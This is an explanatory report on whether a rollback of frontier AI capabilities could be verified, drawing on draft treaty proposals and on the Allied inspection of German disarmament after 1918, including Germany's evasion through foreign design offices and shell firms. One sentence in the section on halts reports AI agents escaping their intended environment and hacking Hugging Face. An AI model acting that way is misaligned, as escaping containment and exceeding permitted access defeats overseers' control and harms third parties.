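# Verifying the Rollback of AI Capabilities When the Knowledge Behind Them Remains

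## What would it mean to roll back an AI capability, and what would remain?

Rolling back an AI capability means giving up something that AI systems can already do. A company or state that agreed to a rollback would delete models it had built, or remove an ability from them, and promise not to build them again. Most proposals under discussion in 2026 would only slow or stop the development of new models. Some past arms control efforts are closer to rollback. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and after 1918 the Allies set out to take away most of Germany's weapons while the people who knew how to make them remained.

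A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached at a given time. It is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. An automated process called training, not a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of them, a little at a time, until the model performs well on its training examples. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Unlike a battleship, the file can be copied, and the original stays in place.

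### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and people. Compute is computing power, measured in single arithmetic operations called FLOP. Chip capacity is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits in its draft treaty using a figure of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. A single H100 would have needed about 96 years for that, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

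Data is the text, code and other material that a model trains on. Algorithms are the design of the network and the recipe for training it. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that they have historically cut the compute needed threefold a year. These researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to AI smarter than humans. The transformer, the design on which current language models rest, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues also guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Papers and code record only some of what these people know.

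Chips are bulky and expensive, and the most advanced ones come from very few factories, so Scher and colleagues build their checks around them. The other things an AI capability depends on can be stored on a disk or in someone's memory. A rollback has to deal with those too, which makes it harder to check than a limit on new training.

### Four kinds of commitment

People use "pause", "pacing" and "slowdown" loosely, and they can mean quite different promises.

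A **cap** sets a limit and allows work below it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a cap that would let progress continue with a delay. An American company could use a model to automate its AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

A **halt** is a commitment to build nothing more capable than what exists. Lifland and colleagues list it separately, as a stopgap, and propose enforcing it by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running finished models for customers. Individual companies have halted parts of their own work. OpenAI paused some frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses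 some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training.

**Withdrawal from use** means the developer stops offering a model to customers, or to its own staff as well, but keeps the weights. It can reverse the decision by loading them again.

A **rollback** gives up the capability itself, so that regaining it would take real work.

A cap or a halt restrains an activity that is easy to notice, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A rollback concerns a model file that somebody already has, which uses almost no power in storage.

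### What each commitment leaves behind

| | After a cap or a halt | After withdrawal from use | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In daily use | In storage | Gone from the machines that inspectors know about; hidden copies may survive |
| Training code and data | In daily use | In storage, or in use for other models | As for the weights |
| Published methods | Public | Public | Public |
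| Staff know-how | In use | Intact | Intact at first |
| Open-weight models | Public | Public | Public |
| AI systems that can do AI research | At work | Idle, unless a similar model stays in service | Gone only if every copy is gone |

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what a rollback can remove. Such models can place dangerous tools beyond any company's ability to monitor or recall, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). If every frontier company deleted its private models tomorrow, everyone would still have the best open-weight model, so a rollback can remove at most the private models' lead over the public ones.

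Some of that lead is lost before a rollback. Developers can train one model on another's output, a technique called distillation, and deleting the original model doesn't affect the models trained this way. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to keep distilling American models.

AI systems that can do AI research have no counterpart in older disarmament. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed evidence on them in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The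 result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also found that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals.

Even with those limits, a hidden copy of such a model would be a forbidden item that could also do much of the work of rebuilding everything else.

### Correct, complete, and how long to rebuild

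Verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence, though not necessarily proof, that another is keeping the rules. Inspectors usually begin with a baseline, a checked inventory of what each party held at the start, and compare later findings against it.

A baseline rests on a declaration, which an inspector has to check for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the listed things exist in the listed places and numbers, and complete if the party has left nothing out. Inspectors can establish correctness by counting at declared sites. To check completeness, they have to search everywhere else, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. For instance, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them, but that count would not include a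 plant that nobody declared.

Model weights create an unusually wide gap between showing that a declaration is correct and showing that it is complete. Suppose a company declares three copies of a model and wipes all three in front of witnesses. The declaration was correct, but an undeclared fourth copy would preserve the capability. Whether any technique could rule out such a copy is a question for specialists in deletion. Anthropic makes a similar point about training. It ranks detection as a lower standard than verification, and considers even detection much harder for AI training than for other technologies, because a training run uses general-purpose inputs and is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

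Since the knowledge survives any rollback, an inspector also has to estimate how long a party would need to regain the capability after deciding to break the agreement. If rebuilding would take years, imperfect inspection may be good enough, because the other parties would have time to notice and respond. If it would take weeks, they would have to catch the breach almost as soon as it began.

### How one draft treaty treats existing models

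Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training.

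The main ban starts below the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The precedents cited for this are the Washington treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which also set limits below what the parties already had. The parallel holds only in part, because those treaties made the parties get rid of the surplus, while the draft would let people go on using the 50 to 100 AI models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The practical reason given is that many of these models are open-weight, so nobody could stop their use, whereas stopping large modifications to them looks feasible. In the terms used above, the draft combines a halt at the frontier with a cap on smaller training, but does not roll back existing models.

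The proposed treaty's baseline is a register of chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction. Checking the listed chips is laborious but ordinary work, while finding unlisted ones can be harder. The proposal rates finding a data centre with 100,000 chips as easy, one with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, one with 1,000 as uncertain, and one with fewer than 100 as likely to be difficult. Consolidation may not be enough if a government undermines its own effort, so the proposal falls back on intelligence work and on challenge inspections approved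 by the treaty's council.

The limit of 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training thresholds. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A cheat with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The limit gives less protection against post-training. Someone with a downloaded open-weight model that fits into the chips' memory could cross the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, on a cluster small enough to stay off the register. The paper calls its numbers guesses that need further study and mentions 8 chips as a possible lower limit.

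Algorithmic progress would reduce all these figures. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, or nine days on those 16 chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though this rule has serious verification problems of its own.

The paper considers a harsher design in which the parties dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. The paper concludes that the gain in rebuilding time, which it calls breakout time, does not clearly justify losing all the useful work that chips do, given that inspectors could monitor how the chips are used.

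Politics also shaped the draft. An earlier web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same thresholds but gave control to a global agency with a 15-member council. Under that version, a training run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. In the later text, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body.

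Leaving old models in use depended on a judgement about how capable they were. Scher and colleagues wrote that, in August 2025, existing AI did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much merely by running. But once a model could do catastrophic harm in use, or substantially automate AI development, they wrote, rules on training would no longer be enough, and the parties would also have to control use, by more invasive means. Anthropic's figures from May 2026 suggest that AI is at least getting close to substantially automating AI development. The case for a rollback starts from the fact that a halt would not remove a dangerous model that already exists.

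### What companies and governments had promised by December 2026

Nobody who controls a frontier model has promised to roll back a capability. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and said it would expect to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wants well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with advance agreement on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

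On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate pause. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) later put the count at 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories' difficulty was that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

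The company leaders followed on September 12. Within nine hours, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself; and a full pacing or pause (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). None of these involves giving up a model. Amodei drew an analogy with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping.

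Competition with China is the recurring objection to slowing AI development. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. According to Axios, the US Treasury's position was that America cannot pause because China will not.

No binding agreement to dismantle a frontier model appears to be in force anywhere. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, consists of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so it doesn't oblige anyone to delete anything. The closest proposal to a rollback in American politics is Senator Bernie Sanders' push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, which Berkowitz describes as the more extreme alternative to what the companies offered.

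## How did the Allies check that Germany had disarmed after 1918?

Evidence on how inspectors check a rollback has to come from past disarmament. Germany after the First World War is a close match for AI rollback because it kept its government and industry as well as its experts. Tanner (1992) reports that the German army withdrew in good order in November 1918, that its General Staff still functioned, and that the arms factories of the Ruhr were undamaged.

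### What Germany had to give up

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, signed on June 28, 1919, set the military terms. Germany could keep an army of 100,000 volunteers, in at most seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. It had to dissolve the Great General Staff, which planned its wars. The treaty banned tanks, armoured cars, poison gas, submarines, and military and naval air forces. The navy could keep 15,000 men and a few surface ships, and could build no new ships above 10,000 tons. Germany could not import or export arms, and could make the permitted kinds only in factories approved by the Allies.

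A few clauses dealt with skills. The limit on divisions was meant to stop Germany from turning its small army into a cadre, a core of trained leaders around which a much larger force could form. The treaty barred Germany from sending military missions abroad and its citizens from going abroad for military training. It also barred schools, shooting clubs and veterans' associations from teaching the use of arms, and the government from preparing for mobilisation.

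Under Article 203 of the Treaty of Versailles, the inspectors supervised only the clauses that had a time limit, such as the requirement that Germany reduce its weapons to the permitted numbers by March 31, 1920. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, count 23 time limits, covering only about half of the conditions in Part V. The permanent bans on gas, tanks, arms imports, mobilisation and missions abroad had none, and the treaty did not make clear who would check them. The inspectors therefore had clear authority to watch Germany get rid of old weapons, but it was doubtful whether they could look for new forbidden work.

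The treaty also set no limit on military spending. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, had proposed one in January 1919, along with a limit on industrial investment, but the committee that drew up the first inspection plan left it out. Tanner writes that Germany took advantage of this to invest heavily in military research and development. Some of the money went into warships. The treaty capped their weight but not the calibre of their guns, so German designers produced fast, heavily armed ships known as pocket battleships. A budget limit would also have given the inspectors spending figures to compare with what they saw in barracks and factories, provided the accounts were honest.

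### The inspectors' powers

On paper, the inspectors had very wide powers of access. Article 205 entitled them, as often as they thought desirable, "to proceed to any point whatever in German territory". The German government had to hand over any document the inspectors considered necessary, attach a representative to each commission and pay all the costs.

Article 204 made the inspectors responsible for seeing that Germany delivered and destroyed all its surplus weapons. Germany supplied the workers and materials for the destruction, while the inspectors chose the collection points, took delivery of the weapons and watched them being destroyed. Tanner contrasts this with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors carried out the disarmament measures themselves. Burns and Urquidi point out that the word "control" misleads English readers, because the French *contrôle* means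 inspection and auditing. Inspectors who were refused could not punish anyone and had to ask higher Allied bodies to put pressure on Berlin.

Tanner reads Article 208, which lists the duties of the inspectors on land, as a sequence of six steps:

1. Collect information on where the restricted items are and how many there are.
2. Carry out a baseline inspection to test that information.
3. Take delivery of the surplus.
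4. Supervise its destruction.
5. Identify the arms factories that may continue under supervision.
6. Supervise the destruction or conversion of all the others.

The order is sensible, but it partly reflects later arms control. Article 208 obliged Germany to notify the inspectors of its depots, fortress armaments and arms factories, and to supply whatever documents they needed. It did not mention a baseline inspection.

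Inspection would stop once Germany had disarmed. After that, Article 213 obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations ordered by majority vote. This was a compromise, because the French prime minister refused to sign a treaty whose disarmament clauses would expire. The British and Americans wanted inspectors in Germany only temporarily, partly because the American delegation knew that the Senate would reject a permanent commitment of troops overseas.

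### Staff, votes and money

The Allies set up separate commissions for the army, the navy and aircraft, all with headquarters in Berlin. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the control commission), led by the French general Charles Nollet, dealt with the army. It had branches for troop numbers, armaments and fortifications. It answered to a military committee under Foch, then to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of the Allied ambassadors in Paris, and finally to the heads of government.

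The best figure for the control commission alone, without the aircraft and naval commissions, is probably 337 officers and about 700 other ranks, which Burns and Urquidi take from Nollet. *Rüstungssteuerung und Verifikation in der Zwischenkriegszeit* (Efinger, 1991), a German study of arms control between the wars, also lists 337 officers (152 French, 109 British, 47 Belgian, 21 Italian and 8 Japanese), though both counts may go back to Nollet. Tanner gives about 400 officers and 1,000 support personnel for all three services, but an organisation chart in the same chapter shows 291 officers, 88 interpreters and 654 inspectors. The total of 400 looks too low, since the aircraft commission began with 258 officers and the naval one still had 236 in August 1921. John Morgan, a British general on the control commission, thought that it was far too small for its task, and Burns and Urquidi agree.

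The commission carried out 33,381 inspections. Efinger calculates that this was about 28 a day, counting only the 39 and a half months in which inspections took place. The first officers arrived in September 1919 and the last inspections ended in early 1927, so there were no inspections for more than half of that period.

The sources also give different costs. The U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, an annotated edition of the treaty, records charges totalling 28.8 million gold marks, with 21.8 million for the control commission, 3.8 million for the naval one and 3.1 million for aircraft. Tanner puts the cost at over 38 million by 1924. The two figures may cover different expenses, because Germany also paid directly for the labour of destruction.

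The control commission at first decided by majority vote. France held four of the nine votes, having taken over the posts reserved for Americans when the United States dropped out. Britain had two, and Italy, Japan and Belgium had one each. France and Belgium usually agreed, and together they could outvote the other three. British officers came to resent this, and in 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors required unanimity, which gave Britain a veto. Tanner writes that the commission's work slowed considerably afterwards. It is hard to say how much the new rule contributed, because a crisis in the Ruhr brought inspections almost to a halt the same year.

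### What Germany destroyed

Progress was slow in 1920. An attempted coup in Berlin and an uprising in the Ruhr interrupted the work that March, just as the treaty deadline ran out. According to Tanner, the German government also delayed on purpose, hoping the Allies would soften the terms. The Allies extended the deadlines. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the terms.

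According to New York Times figures that Tanner quotes, by the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5,855,000 rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines, 14.8 million grenades, 13,383 aircraft and 24,045 aircraft engines.

Major-General Francis Bingham, who headed the armaments branch, gave his own figures in a lecture two years later. According to Papers Past's *Disarming Germany*, a December 1924 newspaper report, the commission had directed the destruction of 33,000 artillery pieces, 38 million rounds for them, 4.5 million rifles and 87,000 machine guns. At the Krupp works in Essen, which had made a gun every hour towards the end of the war, 5,500 tons of machinery had also been destroyed, and the factory was making sewing machines and farm equipment.

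The 1924 count of destroyed rifles is about 1.3 million lower than the 1922 count, although a running total should not fall. The difference equals 13 rifles for every soldier in the permitted army. The earlier count may include weapons that Germans destroyed, or said they had destroyed, when no Allied officer was watching, while Bingham was describing work under the commission's direction. The Allies could not work out from either figure how many rifles were left without knowing how many there had been to begin with.

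### Why there was never a baseline

The armistice of November 11, 1918, required Germany to surrender fixed quantities of weapons, including 5,000 artillery pieces and 25,000 machine guns, but gave the Allies no means of checking what the German army kept.

The treaty took effect in January 1920, nearly seven months after the signing, mainly because nobody knew whether the United States would take part. In the meantime, Germany asked for some trial inspections, hoping to finish within the three months the draft treaty allowed, but there was no working system of control. The German army demobilised largely unobserved for about fourteen months after the armistice.

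Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands in that period. Paramilitary groups formed all over Germany and armed themselves legally, since the armistice did not forbid them. The German authorities also said they had already destroyed large amounts of war material. The Allies could not verify this, which led to lasting disputes, even among themselves. If Germany claimed to have scrapped a million rifles in 1919, an inspector who arrived in 1920 could not tell whether they had been scrapped or hidden.

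Even in a full depot, inspectors had to decide what to count, because the treaty required Germany to surrender "war material" without defining it. The Conference of Ambassadors left the problem to the commissions. Morgan asked whether the term covered a field kitchen, an ambulance, a lorry, or a block of gun steel not yet bored into a barrel. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or explosives. Bingham's branch ruled on the difference between sporting and military rifles, but he admitted that practically the same machines made both.

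German officials often argued that equipment had civilian uses. Bingham recalled one plea to spare military range-finders because they would be good for measuring the height of clouds, and another to keep flamethrowers for burning insects off trees. Range-finders did have a believable peaceful use. Each ruling on such a claim changed what counted as war material, so the size of the German stockpile depended partly on decisions made after the inspections had started.

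The Allies might still have reconstructed a baseline from German records. Foch's committee reported in August 1921 that the commission had not yet received all the lists of weapons held at the armistice. In September 1922 the Allies made the missing statistics one of five outstanding demands. Germany had still not met this demand in July 1924, when the Southland Times' *To Control Germany* (1924) listed documents on wartime production alongside the armistice figures. In June 1925 the Allies were still complaining about papers on stocks and production. Tanner concludes that the Allies never established accurate data on German holdings.

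As a result, the commission could show that many of the declarations it received were correct, but not that they were complete. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave a similar gap, because any chips a party moves before the register exists may never appear on it.

### Access in practice

The right to go anywhere at any time was weaker in practice. Efinger reports that the commission normally gave a German liaison office six days' notice of a visit and sent two officers of different nationalities. Six days was enough time to empty a storeroom but hardly enough to dismantle a gun factory.

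Many of the German liaison officers who were supposed to help the inspectors obstructed them. Burns and Urquidi describe officers who said they could not answer a question without higher authority, or who delayed visits to barracks and factories by warning that a crowd might attack the inspectors. Some failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry.

The German government argued that Article 205 allowed inspectors to visit private plants repeatedly but not to stay in them permanently. Foch ruled that it allowed a permanent presence, and the commission sent eight officers to Essen to watch the main arms works continuously. Germany challenged the arrangement several times without success. A permanent presence matters in an arms factory because resident inspectors can see what the machines make all year, not just on the day of a visit.

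In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. This dispute did more than anything else to stop the inspections, though it was not about disarmament. The German government responded with passive resistance and refused to take part in any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. The commission made three visits that year without those officers, and then the British declined to continue without their colleagues. Apart from these visits and two more in January 1924, the commission did almost no inspecting for 20 months. Efinger dates the German army's more active work on forbidden weapons to 1923 as well. The inspectors still had their treaty rights but could not exercise them without some German cooperation.

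### The general inspection

Inspections resumed after a compromise that did not settle the main disagreement. Germany wanted one last check, by a new body, limited to the five demands of 1922, after which the League would take over. The Allies accepted the limit but rejected the new body, and refused to promise that the check would be the last. They issued an ultimatum in May 1924. Germany agreed on June 30, the day the ultimatum expired, still expecting the commission to leave afterwards.

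The general inspection began on September 8, 1924 and ended on January 25, 1925 according to Burns and Urquidi, or January 27 according to Efinger. The inspectors made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks and more than 2,000 in all. Few serious incidents occurred, but the German defence ministry and the patriotic associations resisted passively.

Efinger writes that the inspection showed Germany had met about 95% of its obligations. Tanner, drawing on Efinger's research, says that Germany had complied "in 95 percent of the cases". Both figures are shares of obligations or cases, since nobody could have calculated a share of weapons without a baseline. A percentage of obligations also depends on how someone divides up the treaty, so a missing document could count as much as a surviving General Staff.

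The remaining 5% deserves more attention than the 95%. On January 5, 1925, the Allies listed six ways Germany had failed to meet its obligations. Germany had re-formed the General Staff under another name. It was recruiting and training men for short periods, which the treaty forbade because it would build up a reserve of trained soldiers. Many factories had not converted to civilian work, some surplus weapons remained, the police still had a military character, and parliament had not passed all the necessary laws. The demands of 1922 had not included the General Staff or short-term training.

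A fuller list followed in June, with thirteen headings and about 100 demands. It added fortifications, the arms trade and the missing documents on stocks and production. According to the accompanying note, Germany's defaults together would let it rebuild an army on the model of "a nation in arms". Much of what remained could not be scrapped, including a planning staff, a training system, and factories that could return to making weapons. Germany would need these to rearm, and the commission had found them harder to deal with than rifles.

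Germany replied in October 1925 with four lists, covering what it had done, what it would finish by November 15, what it could arrange by then, and what involved "special difficulties". Foch's committee accepted the first three and reported that serious differences remained only over the General Staff, the strength of the police and secret military associations. The Allies then withdrew their troops from the northern zone of the Rhineland, finishing on January 31, 1926. They had kept them there past the January 1925 deadline because of Germany's defaults. Tanner mistakes this withdrawal for the end of the whole Rhineland occupation, which lasted until 1930.

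### Checking after the commission

The control commission closed on January 31, 1927. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, by December 1926 the parties had settled more than half of the 100 or more questions open in June 1925. One of the last questions concerned new fortifications on Germany's eastern border. The Allies had wanted 88 demolished and Germany had offered to demolish 20. On February 1, 1927, they agreed on 28.

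Germany would not accept another inspection team, so individual technical experts from the Allied countries went instead. By the middle of the year they had confirmed that all 28 structures had been demolished. This was much easier than most of the commission's work, because both sides had agreed on exactly which structures to demolish and concrete is difficult to hide.

Any broader inspection now depended on Article 213. In September 1924, the League's Council had adopted a procedure under which any member government could report a suspicion. A committee of serving officers would prepare an investigation, and if the Council approved it, at least three experts of different nationalities would carry out any local inquiry. A resolution of March 1925 gave these experts extensive rights of entry and search. The Council asked Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to promise cooperation, but none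 gave the assurance it wanted.

The League never used these powers in Germany, which had joined in September 1926 and sat on the Council. The only case under the rules concerned Hungary. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers at a border station opened five railway wagons from Italy that were declared as "machine parts" and found parts for machine guns. The Council took up the matter and in June adopted a resolution of regret, without having found out where the weapons were going.

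## How did Germany keep forbidden weapons work alive abroad and through shell firms?

From 1920 onwards, the German armed forces moved some of their forbidden work abroad, to places such as a drawing office in The Hague and an airfield in Russia. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in German territory, but they had no right to enter these sites. The armed forces paid for much of the work through shell firms, companies that exist to hide who is doing or paying for something. Historians know a great deal about the navy's submarine work because the Allies captured the navy's files in 1945 and used some of them as evidence at the Nuremberg trials.

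### A design team that stayed employed

Article 191 of the treaty forbade Germany to build or buy submarines, and the Allies took this to cover design as well. Rössler (1997), in *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros*, a history of the German submarine design offices, writes that the navy and the shipyards had closed all these offices by mid-1919 and destroyed many of their papers. The designers still needed work, and in July 1919 Ulrich Blum, a former officer of the navy's submarine inspectorate, suggested that Krupp's shipyard in Kiel, Germaniawerft, draw up submarine plans and sell them abroad through middlemen. Krupp was not interested yet, but it kept its submarine designers.

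The first sales were in 1920, when two yards, with the navy's consent, sold Japan the plans of a large wartime submarine and a minelayer. Several designers went to Japan as advisers, and a former member of the German navy's trials commission helped to test the boats that Japan built from the plans. In 1921 Argentina hired Karl Bartenbach, who had commanded submarine flotillas in the war, and two naval engineers to advise on a submarine fleet. Argentina hoped to build ten boats from German plans.

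The Argentine project collapsed, but it had prompted the German navy to ask three yards to bid together for foreign orders. In July 1922 Germaniawerft, AG Weser and Vulcan founded N.V. Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding". Hans Techel, who had taken over submarine design at Krupp's yard in 1907, became its technical director, and Blum ran the commercial side.

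The Dutch government refused to register a company with German managers, so for three years IvS worked from an office in Kiel under a Dutch name. Then a lawyer in The Hague registered it under his own name. About ten people, most of them engineers from Techel's old office, moved there in the summer of 1925, taking Germany's submarine know-how with them. Techel followed in February 1926.

IvS's first important order came from Turkey, for two boats based on the UB III, a German submarine type from the First World War. The German navy supported the order with 1 million Reichsmarks (about $240,000) from a secret fund, and a Rotterdam yard built the boats in 1927. The boats were not technically new, but IvS wrote its contracts so that its employees, many of them former naval officers, helped choose and train the crews and took part in the sea trials. This let Germans go to sea in new submarines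 while the treaty forbade Germany to own any.

The next boat was closer to what the navy wanted for itself. In early 1926 naval planners considered which submarines to build if war came. They wanted types that yards could start at once and finish quickly, and in May they chose three designs from 1917 and 1918. Hardly any drawings of one of them, the UG, survived, so the navy paid IvS to design it again and test it by building one in a friendly country.

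Germany arranged to develop a prototype submarine in Spain, where the industrialist Horacio Echevarrieta owned a shipyard in Cádiz. According to the CIA study *The Lohmann Affair*, the German captains Walther Lohmann and Wilhelm Canaris made the deal in 1926. Lohmann controlled the navy's secret money, and Canaris later headed German military intelligence. They also wanted the project to train German technicians. The boat's new torpedo tubes eliminated the large air bubble that usually gave away a submarine's position when it fired.

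The partnership with Echevarrieta was expensive, and the design changed several times and grew by about 100 cubic metres. The yard launched the boat, known as E-1, in October 1930 and tested it at sea the next year. The Spanish navy lost interest, and Turkey bought the boat in 1935. By then it had served its purpose for Germany as the forerunner of the German Type IA, of which AG Weser built two boats. Soviet engineers had attended the trials, and the Soviet navy developed its S class from the same design.

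In 1930 IvS ordered a small submarine from a yard in Turku, Finland, officially as a commercial prototype. Bartenbach, who was in the country as naval expert to the Finnish armed forces, oversaw the work. The agreement with the Finnish government did not mention Germany. It gave Finland the first option on the boat and otherwise allowed a sale only to League of Nations members with the right to own submarines, so the German navy could not have taken delivery. The navy needed the trial results and the drawings more than the boat. Germans tested the submarine off Turku in 1933 and 1934. The yard had welded the hull instead of riveting it, which made it stronger and quicker to build, and the boat could dive more than twice as deep as earlier German ones. Finland took it over in August 1934 and later named it *Vesikko*. A yard in Kiel then built six almost identical boats, U-1 to U-6, the first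 of the German Type II.

IvS also had a draft of the Type VII by early 1934. This type became the most numerous German submarine of the Second World War and was derived from the wartime designs that the planners had picked in 1926.

Almost all of these contracts were lawful for the buyer. Turkey, Spain and Finland were entitled to own submarines, and a Dutch company was entitled to design them. An inspector with full access to the office in The Hague would have found ordinary export business. To recognise a German programme, he would have had to know who owned the company and who received its drawings.

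### Hidden money and cover companies

The navy hid its stake in IvS behind Mentor Bilanz, a firm it set up in Berlin on July 1, 1925, supposedly to audit books, handle financial transactions and give advice. Robert Moraht, a former submarine commander, headed the firm, which had rooms in the same building as the navy's weapons department. Mentor Bilanz passed the navy's money to IvS and in return held 28% of the company, while the three yards held 24% each.

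A second shell firm, Tebeg, shared the building. Rössler describes it as a kind of procurement office for wartime needs beyond what the treaty allowed. Scherff, in *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, an outline of the navy's own account that prosecutors used at Nuremberg, lists it as a disguised naval office that studied raw materials and industrial capacity. Inside the naval command, Captain Arno Spindler ran the submarine desk under the cover of defence against submarines. RealClearHistory's *Look Inside Prepping, Training of U-Boat Crews* (2020) says that his first report, in November 1926, discussed which type of boat the navy should choose, with the teaching material available for training crews as a main factor.

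The money for all this came from Lohmann. He was a logistics officer who had won the trust of the navy's commander, and in early 1923 he took charge of the "black" funds, which the navy kept for secret purposes. The CIA study traces three sources:

- at least $25 million from the sale of warships and submarines that Germany had scrapped in 1919 and 1920 on Allied orders
- about $2.5 million from money that parliament voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr, which the armed forces used to grow beyond the treaty limits
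- about $2.25 million from smaller sources

Most of the money for the evasion therefore came from disarmament. The limit on German military spending that Foch had wanted would not have caught this money automatically, because it was never in the published budget. The scrap sales were probably the easiest part for outsiders to trace, since the Allies knew which ships Germany had broken up.

Most payments went through the Berliner Bankverein, a bank in which Lohmann bought a controlling interest in March 1925. This let the firms he supported receive navy money without dealing with the navy. Only one inspector, whom Lohmann had picked, audited the funds, and he had no authority to ask whether a payment was sensible.

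Lohmann funded aircraft as well as submarines. He subsidised the manufacturers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, and in 1926 he bought the Casper Aircraft Company to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters, bombers and reconnaissance planes. By 1927 Germany had several successful prototypes. Dornier's Swiss subsidiary was working on a twelve-engine flying boat, which the navy wanted for patrols because it could refuel at sea. It turned out that the aircraft could not fly high enough. Severa, a flying service with bases on the German coast, employed pilots with combat experience. They flew tactical exercises with the fleet and taught about a dozen young naval officers a year to fly.

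Aircraft with both civilian and military uses made this kind of concealment easier. Submarines have few believable civilian uses, so the navy had to build its prototypes abroad. But an air service or aircraft factory could work openly in Germany, and an inspector would have had to guess an aircraft's purpose from small differences in design.

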